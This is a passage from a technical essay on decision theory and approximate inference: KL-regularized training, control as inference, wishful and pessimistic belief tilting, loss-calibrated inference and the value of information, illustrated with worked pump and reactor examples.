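Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was not a good framework for this kind of training. They acknowledged that their own account gave little practical guidance and did not explain why the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Developers kept describing training in terms of reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) describes reward maximization with a KL penalty as the objective of PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms. *A Quantitative Characterization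 of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the two descriptions interchangeably, since they are mathematically equivalent. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had found the exponential form years earlier, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

It is a further question whether the trained model is literally a posterior. One can always call the tilted distribution the posterior given that the assistant accepted its draft, but the acceptance is a device of the procedure and tells the assistant nothing about the world. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out what a literal reading requires. A single joint distribution P must cover actions, contexts and signals, and the tilted policy must equal the probability of each action given the context and the signal. Then

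reward + value afterwards − value beforehand = β × log [ P(action | context, signal) / P(action | context) ]

where the values summarize what the agent can expect after and before the action. The right-hand side measures how strongly the signal favours the action, so rewards are no longer free for a designer to choose independently of the probabilities.

In a Bayesian update, the prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is. A signal that raises the third reply's probability from 0.10 to 0.34 can therefore arrive at most 29% of the time. If the developers were always going to apply the same scores, the signal would be certain to arrive, and a literal posterior would equal the prior. Training with a reward fixed in advance therefore has the form of a Bayesian update, but the model does not learn from it the way the pump agent learns from an alarm.

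Even when the condition holds, the policy determines only relative rewards. Adding 100 to all three scores, and to the value beforehand, leaves every probability unchanged. An observer who knows β could infer that the third reply earns 2 more than the first, but could not tell whether either reply is good or compare rewards across contexts. Ortega adds a second condition for an agent that can also update in the other direction, from actions to signals. If the value of knowing both the signal and the action does not depend on which came first, the reward for the action minus the value of having the signal must equal the reward for the signal minus the value of having taken the action.

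### Conditioning on success

Control as inference turns the same idea into a general method of planning. Control theorists developed versions of it in the 2000s, and later work usually cites the account in Sergey Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). The designer adds a yes-or-no variable to the agent's model for whether each step is "optimal". The probability that a step is optimal is exp(r), where r is the step's reward. The agent then assumes that every step is optimal and infers which actions it is probably taking. This is useful because any inference algorithm can then be used for planning. If each action has only one possible outcome, the method makes plans with high rewards more probable without changing the agent's model of the world.

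The method can go wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a gamble gives 2 or −1 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the safe action. Conditioning on success gives the safe action a weight of exp(1), or 2.72, and the gamble a higher weight of ½ exp(2) + ½ exp(−1), or 3.88.

These weights are above 1, so they cannot be probabilities, but subtracting 2 from every reward brings them to 1 or below without changing their ratio. Of 1,000 agents that play safe, 368 then count as successes. Of 1,000 that gamble, 525 do, including all 500 lucky ones and 25 unlucky ones. A successful agent is therefore more likely to have gambled than played safe, and a successful gambler has a 95% chance of having been lucky. These results apply only to successful agents, and an agent that has yet to choose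 cannot assume it will be one of them.

The method has changed the probabilities of the coin toss as well as those of the agent's choice. In terms of the original trade-off, the agent acts as if it could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 95% for a penalty of 0.50. That would make the average reward 1.86, or 1.36 after the penalty, which is more than the safe payment of 1. Sergey Levine identifies the same fault. He explains that the agent behaves as if it had some control over how the world responds, and that such policies "can lead to disastrously bad outcomes".

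Holding the world model fixed corrects this problem. The agent can still choose any policy, but each action's outcomes must keep their true probabilities, so the gamble is valued at its average utility of 0.5. Its weight becomes exp(0.5), or 1.65, compared with 2.72 for the safe action. An agent that starts out equally likely to take either action now gambles 38% of the time, down from 59%. It still gambles that often because it is penalized for departing from its default. As that penalty shrinks toward zero, the corrected agent's probability of gambling falls to zero, while the uncorrected agent's rises to one.

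The repaired method uses structured variational inference to approximate the posterior conditioned on success, choosing the closest distribution that keeps the environment's dynamics unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same correction, and *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) calls it vital for the resulting policy to be meaningful in the real environment.

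### Tilting beliefs about the world

The unrepaired planner becomes optimistic by accident. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, propose that people tilt their beliefs for a reason, because some beliefs are comforting or socially useful and changing one's mind takes effort. Let p(s) be a person's prior for each state s, and p(o|s) the probability of the observation o in that state. The person adopts the distribution q that maximizes

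Σ q(s) × c_s + α × Σ q(s) × log p(o|s) − λ × KL(q‖p)

Here c_s is how welcome it is to believe in s, α is how much the person cares about explaining the observation, and λ is the cost of changing one's mind. This is the earlier trade-off with c_s + α × log p(o|s) as the utility and λ in place of β, so the solution is again a tilt:

q(s) ∝ p(s) × p(o|s)^(α/λ) × exp(c_s/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If all states are equally welcome and α equals λ, the formula is Bayes' rule. The person underreacts to evidence if α is smaller than λ and overreacts if α is larger. The last factor does not depend on the evidence and makes the result a wishful belief.

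Suppose the pump agent has α = λ = 1, and believing that the pump is sound is worth 2 more to it than believing that it is faulty. After an alarm, the tilt multiplies the odds of a fault by exp(−2), about 0.135, which lowers the agent's credence in a fault from 0.155 to 0.024. This is below the decision threshold of 0.048, so the agent keeps the pump running and its expected loss rises from 0.845 to 3.10. Any tilt above 1.30 would have the same effect. The agent never shuts the pump down, which raises its average loss per period from 0.138 to 0.400.

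If comfort and losses are on the same scale, lowering the credence by 0.131 means the agent gains 2 × 0.131, or about 0.26, in comfort but loses 2.26. The formula leaves out this loss because it includes the value of beliefs but not actions. Hyland and Albarracin acknowledge that they have not yet fully connected their model to action.

The tilt does more damage over time the more often the agent applies it. When α equals λ, tilting once is the same as starting with a prior of 0.0028 instead of 0.02 and updating correctly from then on. If the fault persists and each alarm is independent evidence, a second alarm raises the credence to 0.18 and the agent shuts the pump down. If the agent tilts again after every alarm, each alarm multiplies its odds by only 1.22 instead of 9, and it needs five alarms before it shuts the pump down.

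Hyland and Albarracin ran simulations to see whether their formula reproduces familiar human biases. In one, two agents with the same prior saw the same evidence but had opposite preferences about what to believe. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ was low and close together when it was high. For instance, if both start with a credence of 0.3, the evidence is uninformative and each values its preferred state 1 more than the alternative, they move to 0.54 and 0.14 when λ is 1, but only to 0.32 and 0.28 when it is 10. The agreement at high λ comes from the agents' reluctance to change their beliefs, so it would persist even if their shared prior were badly wrong.

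In another simulation, an agent chose between welcome evidence that required a large change of mind and unwelcome evidence that required a small one. It chose the welcome evidence when λ was low and the unwelcome evidence when λ was high. Hyland and Albarracin regard such biases as adaptive responses to real burdens. The simulations show that the formula can produce these patterns, but future experiments would have to test whether people follow it.

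*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) offers a different model of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one has a motive to reach. An unconscious process first computes an ordinary posterior, then calculates the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, allowing for the chance that it is false, much as Pascal did in his wager on the existence of God. The hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief, and the person's confidence is the difference between that value and the next highest. In the pump example, accepting that there is a fault has an expected loss of 0.845, and accepting that there is none has an expected loss of 3.10. Rigoli's agent therefore believes in the fault with a confidence of 2.26, although its unconscious posterior probability of a fault is 0.155. Given the same evidence, an agent that tilts towards comfort believes that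 there is no fault.

The models also predict different things about people. Tilting works like a biased prior, so it should generally make welcome hypotheses seem more probable. In Rigoli's model, the agent gets any benefit of the pump being sound whichever hypothesis it accepts, so that benefit cancels out and only the harm from being wrong matters. Rigoli argues that the evidence favours this model, since reviews have found optimism in some studies, pessimism in others and neither in the rest.

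The best evidence Rigoli cites is a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues, in which participants estimated the chance that a child in an orchard would pick a poisonous apple. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their judgment by building a fence than when he could do nothing. But participants may have given a higher number than they believed in order to warn the father. Rigoli's measure of confidence has a related problem, because the agent's confidence in a fault would double if both kinds of error became twice as harmful, even without new evidence. What Rigoli calls a belief behaves more like a decision about what to treat as true, and in expected utility theory, values are supposed to influence decisions.

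### Deliberate pessimism

Reversing the sign of the tilt raises the probability the agent assigns to bad outcomes. A tilt of 2 towards the fault raises the pump agent's credence from 0.155 to 0.576. If a missed fault carries a loss of 20, the agent shuts the pump down, which is the right decision. If both errors carry a loss of 1, the agent still shuts it down because its credence is above 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.845 instead of 0.155. The credence of 0.576 is also further from the correct posterior than the wishful 0.024.

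The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more careful form of pessimism, known as multiplier preferences, which *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) summarizes. The agent has a model p but suspects that it is wrong. It judges each action as if an opponent could choose the probabilities, at a price of θ for each unit of KL divergence from p. The opponent's best choice is to tilt p towards high losses, and the action then counts as having a loss of

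θ × log E_p[exp(loss/θ)]

As θ grows, the penalty for distorting the model rises, so the opponent distorts it less and the agent's behavior approaches ordinary expected utility maximization. *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021) derives the same exponential form for the worst-case belief.

If θ is 10 and a missed fault carries a loss of 20, the opponent raises the probability of a fault to 0.576 when the agent considers running the pump, and running counts as a loss of 6.89. When the agent considers shutting down, the bad possibility is that the pump is sound, so the opponent lowers the probability of a fault to 0.143, and shutting down counts as a loss of 0.85. The agent keeps its posterior of 0.155 and tests each action against the possibility that would make it a mistake, rather than adopting one pessimistic belief for both.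 If the two mistakes carried equal losses, the tests would be equally severe and the agent would correctly leave the pump running, whereas an agent with a fixed credence of 0.576 would shut it down.

Ortega and colleagues use this kind of pessimism to explain a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One box holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and another holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first box whichever colour wins, although no single credence about the second box makes it the worse bet for both colours. Suppose every mixture is equally probable and the prize is worth 1. A bet on either box then has an expected utility of 0.5. If θ is 0.5, the pessimistic value of a bet on the second box is only 0.42 for either colour, because a pessimistic agent gives more weight to mixtures with fewer balls of the colour it bets on.

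Multiplier preferences are equivalent to a form of risk aversion. The pessimistic loss is calculated from an average over the honest model p, and taking the logarithm of that average doesn't change which action has the lower loss. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one that trusts p and minimizes the average of exp(loss/θ), which gives large losses disproportionate weight. For example, if an alarm raises the credence in a fault to 0.155, and a missed fault has a loss of 4 and a needless shutdown a loss of 1, then the expected loss is 0.62 for keeping the pump running and 0.845 for shutting it down. An ordinary agent keeps it running. With θ at 2, the pessimistic losses are 1.38 and 0.87, so the pessimistic agent shuts it down. An agent that trusts the credence of 0.155 but minds a missed fault almost ten times as much as a needless shutdown does the same. An observer couldn't tell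 from these choices whether the agent distrusted its model or disliked risk.

Control engineers found the same equivalence. The survey *Ergodic Risk-sensitive control* (2023) credits Jacobson with the game against an opponent, and Glover and Doyle with the link between attitudes to risk and protection against a wrong model. In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026), a single parameter multiplies the cost inside the exponential. The controller avoids risk when this parameter is positive and seeks risk when it is negative. The unrepaired planner that preferred the gamble has a negative parameter.

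Pessimism is justified by the upper limit it gives on an action's true expected loss. The opponent could have chosen the true probabilities, so this loss is at most the action's pessimistic loss plus θ times the KL divergence of the truth from the model. If faults really follow 30% of alarms, the divergence is 0.066, and the expected loss of running on is at most 6.89 + 0.66 = 7.55. The actual expected loss is 6, nearly twice the 3.10 expected under the agent's model. An optimistic tilt gives a limit on how well things can go, which is little use to an agent worried about losses. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* applies deliberate pessimism to agents that learn from a fixed record of past experience. Pessimism suits these agents because they cannot test a doubtful prediction before relying on it.

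### Whether optimism can pay

A false belief can be useful if it has effects apart from the choices it leads to. Rigoli discusses an evolutionary theory on which people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because someone who believes a falsehood gives fewer signs of lying. The head of an oil company might argue more convincingly against climate change after coming to disbelieve in it. But the same person also has to decide where to build refineries, and the false belief does the same kind of harm to that decision as it did in the pump example.

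Optimism can also help an agent by making it try things. Suppose the earlier gamble instead pays either 2 every time or −1 every time, with equal probability, so that one try reveals which. Over ten rounds, the safe action earns 10. Trying the gamble first, and switching to the safe action if it pays −1, earns 20 or 8, for an average of 14. With only two rounds the plans are equally good on average, and with one round the safe action is better. In the original gamble each round's outcome is independent, so trying it teaches the agent nothing, and an optimist earns on average 0.5 less per round than it would from the safe action, however long it plays.

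*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that control as inference overlooks this benefit even after the repair, because it ignores how uncertain the agent is about its environment. In the paper's simplest test, one action is known to give a reward of 1, another gives either 2 or −2 every time, with equal probability, and many others give slightly less than 1. The best plan is to try the unknown action first and then repeat whichever action is best. This plan gets 3 less than an agent that already knows the answer if the unknown action is bad, and the same amount if it is good, for an average loss of 1.5. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from control as inference, values the unknown action at its average of 0 and seldom tries it. Its losses grow at least in proportion to the number of actions.

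An algorithm called K-learning does much better, losing at most 2.2 on average. It gives more weight to the higher possible values of each action, so an action that might be very good gets a score above its average. This bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the action and learns more about its value. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a grid where the agent finds the only reward by moving right at every step. K-learning still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) continues this work with a different quantity, the posterior probability that the best policy would lead the agent to a given state and action.

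An agent that didn't overrate the unknown action would also try it if it could plan far enough ahead. Such planning is infeasible in all but the simplest problems, so optimism serves as a substitute that takes less computation. K-learning limits this optimism to the scores that guide the agent's choices, and it computes those scores from an ordinary posterior. An agent that used the scores to predict its own reward would overestimate it.

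## Approximating beliefs where errors cost most

K-learning computes its scores from an ordinary posterior, but an agent that can only approximate its posterior cannot safely wait until it chooses to consider its losses. An approximation is more accurate in some places than in others, and the agent may do better to be accurate where a mistake would cause the greatest loss. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues developed this idea in 2011, and researchers now call it loss-calibrated inference.

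### A reactor with two likely temperatures

Their example is a nuclear plant whose operator is unsure of its temperature. Running the plant above a critical temperature causes a meltdown, which is a very large loss. Shutting it down is a moderate loss at any temperature. The operator's posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical temperature, and the operator wants to approximate it with a Gaussian, which has only one peak.

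Suppose the posterior has 90% of its probability on a bell curve centred on 300 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and 10% on one centred on 360 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. The critical temperature is 350 degrees. A meltdown has a loss of 20 and a shutdown has a loss of 1, so the decision threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 350 | Best action |
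|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior p | 306 | 20 | 0.098 | Shut down |
| Gaussian with the lowest KL(q‖p) | 300 | 10 | below 0.000001 | Keep running |
| Gaussian with the lowest KL(p‖q) | 306 | 20 | 0.016 | Keep running |
| A wider Gaussian | 306 | 30 | 0.071 | Shut down |

Variational inference, a standard way to fit an approximation q, minimizes KL(q‖p). This measure heavily penalizes q for putting probability where p has very little, so the best Gaussian covers the large peak and misses the small one. Minimizing KL(p‖q) gives a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior, but still puts too little probability above 350. With either approximation, the operator keeps the plant running, at an expected loss of 1.95 instead of 1. The wider Gaussian leads to the right decision, even though it fits worse by both measures than the Gaussian that minimizes KL(p‖q).

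Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore judge an approximation by the decision it leads to. Let R_p(h) be the expected loss of action h under the exact posterior, and let h_q be the action that looks best under q. Their measure is

d_L(p‖q) = R_p(h_q) − R_p(h_p)

This is 0.95 for the first two Gaussians and 0 for the third. Since there are only two actions, infinitely many other Gaussians also score 0.

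KL divergence is a special case of d_L. Suppose the agent's task is to report a probability distribution h, and its loss is −log h(θ) if the true state turns out to be θ. The best report under q is q itself, so

d_L(p‖q) = −Σ p(θ) log q(θ) + Σ p(θ) log p(θ) = KL(p‖q)

Minimizing KL(p‖q) is right for an agent that has to report the whole distribution, but it may be wrong for an agent whose decisions make some errors matter more than others, such as one running a reactor.

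A small enough KL divergence guarantees the right decision. In *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, Plummer (2026) calculates the margin, which is the smallest divergence from the exact posterior that can change the decision. In the reactor example, any q with KL(q‖p) below 0.015 leads to a shutdown, but the Gaussian with the lowest divergence is at about 0.105. The margin depends on the losses as well as the posterior. For the pump agent with a credence of 0.155, it is 0.058 if the loss from a missed fault is 20 times the loss from a needless shutdown, and 0.32 if the two losses are equal.

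### Bringing the loss into inference

An agent cannot minimize d_L directly, because calculating R_p requires the exact posterior. The agent can usually multiply the prior by the likelihood for any one state, but it cannot add up the results over all states. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs only the first of these:

1. Choose a number M above the largest possible loss, and define the utility U(θ, h) as M minus the loss of action h in state θ, so that it is always positive.
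2. Choose a starting action h.
3. Multiply the posterior probability of each state by the utility of h in that state, which gives a new target p̃(θ) ∝ p(θ) × U(θ, h).
4. Find the permitted approximation q with the lowest KL(q‖p̃).
5. Keep q fixed and find the action with the highest average log utility, Σ q(θ) × log U(θ, h).
6. Go back to step 3 with this action, and stop when the action no longer changes.

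The justification is an inequality that holds for any q:

log Σ p(θ) × U(θ, h) ≥ Σ q(θ) × log [ p(θ) × U(θ, h) / q(θ) ]

The left side is the log of the action's expected utility, the quantity to maximize. The gap between the two sides is KL(q‖p̃). Step 4 minimizes this gap over the permitted approximations, and step 5 changes the action to raise the right side.

Step 3 gives more weight to states in which the current action does well, which can make the agent repeat a bad decision. Suppose the pump's alarm has sounded, a missed fault has a loss of 20 and M is 21. Keeping the pump running then has a utility of 1 if there is a fault and 21 if there is none. An agent that starts with this action lowers the probability of a fault from 0.155 to 0.009 in step 3, so it chooses the same action again in step 5. An agent that starts with shutting down gets a weighted probability of 0.162 and correctly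 chooses to shut down again. If M is 100, the weighting has less effect, so the first agent's probability falls only to 0.128 and that agent switches to shutting down.

As M grows, the weighting fades and the algorithm turns into ordinary variational inference. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* points out that adding a constant to every utility has this effect, even though it never changes which decision is best. The paper recommends setting the lowest utility to zero for the strongest calibration. That would be risky in the pump example, because an agent that started by keeping the pump running would assign zero probability to a fault.

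### How much the losses help

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 artificial classification problems with 15 training examples each. They scored each method from 0, for the best possible decisions, to 1, for the worst. When the decision threshold was 0.1625 and the test cases came from the same range as the training data, accounting for the losses improved the score of a simple Gaussian approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, a general method that aims at a low KL(p‖q), scored 0.0011 without using the losses. At a threshold of 0.05, where the losses were most unequal, the Gaussian approximation scored 0.1891 without the losses and 0.1890 with them, while expectation propagation scored 0.0033.

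Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, brought the losses into expectation propagation too. In their version of the reactor problem, only the new method led to shutting the plant down. Variational inference, its loss-calibrated form and ordinary expectation propagation all left it running. In their classification tests, however, neither loss-calibrated method differed significantly from its ordinary counterpart.

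Neural networks offer more room for improvement, since their approximations are cruder. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks to label every pixel in photographs taken from a car, with a utility function that prioritized pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Most of the gain in average utility came from choosing labels by their expected utility, which raised the standard network's score from 0.619 to 0.676 with no change to the training. Calibration then raised it to 0.685, with larger gains for the important classes. The overlap between predicted and actual pedestrian pixels, as a share of all pixels in either group, rose from 0.06 to 0.13, and the figure for cars rose from 0.28 to 0.39.

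*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* extended the method to decisions that are numbers, such as an estimate of how much a treatment helps. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1% on a small dataset about eight schools, and by 1–4% when predicting how often people would listen to particular musicians. Standard variational inference was about ten times faster in the music test. The results for expectation propagation suggest that an agent with that much extra computing time might do better to use it to compute a more accurate posterior.

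### Sampling extreme outcomes more often

An agent can also estimate an expected utility by imagining a few outcomes and averaging their utilities. Rare disasters make this unreliable. Suppose the pump has no alarm, so the agent's credence in a fault is 0.02. Keeping the pump running has an expected loss of 0.40, compared with about 1 for shutting it down. If the agent imagines ten periods at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains a fault, in which case it estimates the loss at 0. Otherwise its estimate is at least 2, and it shuts the pump down needlessly.

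The psychologists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed that people deal with this problem by utility-weighted sampling, in which they imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen and then correct for it. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018) builds on their work and describes the correction, known as importance sampling. The agent draws outcomes from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and weights each outcome by p/q when it calculates the average. For large samples, the most accurate q is proportional to p multiplied by the distance of the outcome's utility from the average utility. The agent doesn't know that average in advance, so it must start from a rough guess.

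For the pump, the formula sets the probability of imagining a fault at one half, because 0.02 × 19.6 equals 0.98 × 0.4. Each imagined fault gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and each normal period a weight of 1.96. If five of the ten imagined periods contain a fault, the estimated loss is exactly 0.40. If three to seven do, which happens 89% of the time, the estimate is between 0.17 and 0.91. The chance of a needless shutdown falls from 18% to about 5%.

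The estimates are too high on average, at 0.52 instead of 0.40. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which attention to extreme events makes estimates from small samples less variable but introduces a bias. Forgetting the correction would do much more harm, because the agent would believe that the pump was faulty half the time and expect a loss of 10 from running it.

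Evidence from human choices only partly supports the theory. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people learned about gambles by experience. They gave too much weight to extreme outcomes, as the theory predicts, but too little weight to rare ones, and the second effect was considerably larger. This may be because people rely on small samples that often miss the rare event, as the pump agent's random samples do 82% of the time.

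### Learning only what a decision needs

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor by penalizing it for the extra loss its predictions cause the agent, rather than for inaccuracy as ordinary training does. Suppose the probability of a fault is 0.155 and a missed fault results in a loss of 20. A prediction of 0.9 gets no penalty, because it leads to a shutdown just as the correct probability would. A prediction of 0.04 gets a penalty of 2.26. The penalty jumps at the decision threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a training algorithm can't use it to determine which way to adjust a bad prediction. Developers therefore usually train on a smoother substitute.

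Value equivalence is a similar idea for planning. Two models of the world are value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and value estimates, if planning with either one produces the same updated values, even if they describe the world quite differently. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, future value and promising moves but does not have to predict what the board or screen will look like. Similarly, a model of the pump could treat a worn bearing and a leaking seal as one fault if both had the same costs and consequences.

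### When the losses change or someone else needs the belief

If leaking seals became much more expensive than worn bearings, the agent could not use that model to work out which fault to expect. Predictions and approximations that suit one set of losses can also fail when the losses change. In the reactor example, suppose the loss from a meltdown falls from 20 to 12, which raises the threshold to 0.083. The operator should still shut the plant down, but an operator relying on the wider Gaussian would keep it running. That Gaussian also puts the chance that the reactor is below 280 degrees at 0.19, when the correct figure is 0.02.

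In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues object to putting the loss into inference because every change in the utility function then requires a new posterior, even though neither the data nor the prior has changed. Their example is a classifier that can refer difficult cases to an expert. Users may disagree about how much a referral costs, but this is no reason for them to have different beliefs about the case.

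The objection is sound, but ordinary approximations can mislead people too. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the reactor's posterior puts the chance of a temperature below 280 at 0.10, which is five times too high. Plummer gives an example with two pairs of correlated quantities, where each approximation can represent the correlation within only one pair. The approximation that keeps the stronger correlation has a KL divergence of 0.07 from the posterior, and the one that keeps the weaker correlation has 0.62. On a question about the strongly correlated pair, the first approximation has no excess loss and the second has 0.49. On a similar question about the other pair, the first has an excess loss of 0.12 and the second has none. Someone who knew that only the weakly correlated pair mattered should therefore choose the second approximation, despite its worse KL divergence,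 while someone equally likely to face either question should choose the first.

A predictor can also be designed for a range of loss functions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies decision calibration, which requires the agent's estimate of its average loss to be correct for every loss function and every decision rule in a chosen set. After an alarm, a predicted probability of 0.9 for a pump fault fails this test even when it leads to the right action, because it implies that shutting the pump down has an expected loss of 0.1, when the actual expected loss is 0.845.

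Another solution is to keep the approximate posterior and correct the decisions based on it. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) train a small neural network to turn the approximate predictions into decisions, using examples with known outcomes. They call the gains from earlier loss-calibrated methods "typically meagre". On the music data, their correction reduced the average loss by 7–24% when overestimates and underestimates were penalized in proportion to their size. It did not help with squared errors, where loss-calibrated inference helped a little. In another test, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, and the correction recovered nearly optimal decisions in all three.

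A flexible correction can bypass the model it is meant to correct. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues deliberately fitted a straight line to curved data, an unrestricted network learned to ignore the line and predict the data directly. This may improve the decisions, but the model no longer explains them. A penalty for departing from the model's recommendations prevented the problem.

Vadera and colleagues developed a correction for large neural networks that needs no labelled examples. In an image classification test that allowed referrals, it led to lower losses than both the uncorrected network and a loss-calibrated one, however heavily referrals were penalized. The method fits its corrected probabilities to the original predictions weighted by utility, so users who want to know what the network's evidence supports still need the original predictions.

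### When a weight passes for evidence

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) distinguish a "belief posterior", a credence conditional on evidence, from a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing at random among actions or parameters. They prove that exponentially tilting a prior with a loss gives a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that depends only on the data. This is because the probabilities of all possible observations must add up to 1 in every state.

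The pump's alarm passes this test. When there is a fault, the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 and stays silent with probability 0.1. When there is no fault, these probabilities are reversed. Suppose a cautious engineer multiplies the weight of a fault by exp(2), whether or not the alarm sounds. The figures for a fault become 6.65 and 0.74, while those for a sound pump stay the same. No sensor could have these probabilities, because the figures for a fault add up to 7.39 instead of 1. The engineer's factor favours a fault whatever the alarm does, whereas real evidence can also count against one.

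Like a wishful tilt, such a weight does more damage if the agent applies it at every update. With M at 21, the agent that started by keeping the pump running divides the odds of a fault by 21, which more than cancels the alarm's factor of 9. If it stores the result as its new belief and starts with the same action each time, every alarm makes it more confident that the pump is sound. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues consider a single decision and exclude the question of how to update the approximation on later observations.

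Cobb and colleagues found a similar problem with the common practice of giving more weight to errors on important classes when training classifiers. The training loss in their networks represents how noisy the labels are, so giving a class more weight amounts to assuming that its labels are more reliable. They tested this on images of handwritten digits after replacing half of the training labels at random. The network with weighted classes overfitted the false labels and had lower utility than the standard network. The loss-calibrated network, which kept the utility separate from the model of the noise, did best.

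Importance sampling avoids the mistake by recording how much it distorts each probability and dividing by that amount. Morais and Pillow's method allows a partial correction because it stores the utility as a separate factor, which the agent can remove to get an approximate posterior for other purposes. Removing that factor doesn't fully undo the utility's influence, which also affected how the method fitted the other factors.

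## When an agent should pay to learn

An agent can sometimes get more evidence before it acts. Suppose the pump's alarm has sounded, and an engineer offers to open the pump and find out for certain whether it is faulty. If a missed fault has a loss of 20 and a needless shutdown has a loss of 1, then without the inspection the agent would shut the pump down, at an expected loss of 0.845. With the inspection, it would make the right decision and lose nothing, so the inspection is worth 0.845. If both errors have a loss of 1, then without the inspection the agent would keep the pump running, at an expected loss of 0.155, so the inspection is worth 0.155.

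These figures are the value of information, which is the rise in expected utility from being able to choose after seeing new evidence. Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, which is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p × log p. With base-2 logarithms, a credence of 0.155 in a fault has an entropy of 0.62 bits, and the inspection reduces this to zero whatever the engineer finds. Information gain does not depend on losses, so it is 0.62 bits whether the loss from a missed fault is 20 or 1, although the higher loss makes the inspection more than five times as valuable.

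| Credence in a fault | Information gain | Value if a missed fault costs 20 | Value if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 0.28 bits | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.155 | 0.62 bits | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Information gain is highest when the agent's credence that the pump is faulty is 0.5, but the inspection is most valuable at the decision threshold, where the agent is indifferent between shutting the pump down and leaving it running. Raising the loss from a missed fault from 20 to 200 would not increase the inspection's value at a credence of 0.155, because the agent would shut the pump down without inspecting it, and the inspection could only prevent a needless shutdown.

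Inconclusive evidence can still be valuable. The agent could instead consult a second alarm that has the same error rates as the first but errs independently. If the second alarm sounds, the credence in a fault rises to 0.62, and if it stays silent, the credence falls back to 0.02. The information gain is 0.30 bits. If a missed fault carries a loss of 20, consulting the second alarm is worth 0.45, because the agent can keep the pump running when that alarm stays silent. If the losses are equal, consulting it is worth about 0.055.

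### Good's theorem

The value of information was never negative in these examples. The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let a* be the action with the highest expected utility before the agent sees the evidence. It is still available after any result e, so the best action at that point must be at least as good:

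max over a of Σ P(s|e) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ P(s|e) × u(a*, s)

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over all possible results turns the left side into the expected utility of looking and then choosing. On the right, P(e) × P(s|e) sums to P(s), which leaves Σ P(s) × u(a*, s), the expected utility of choosing now. Looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing now, and strictly better if some possible result would make another action better than a*.

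The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the evidence is free, and that gathering it changes neither the available actions nor the events the agent cares about. It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility with a single probability for each event, and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false because it can fail when these assumptions don't hold.

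In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem gives the wrong advice even as a rule of thumb. They recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and learning the answer first only when that is a way to do this. An agent that could wire a perfect fault detector directly to the pump's switch would get the full 0.845 without learning anything.

### When an agent should refuse to look

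The simplest exception is evidence that costs more than it is worth. If the engineer charges 0.3 for the inspection, the agent should pay when a missed fault means a loss of 20 and refuse when the losses are equal.

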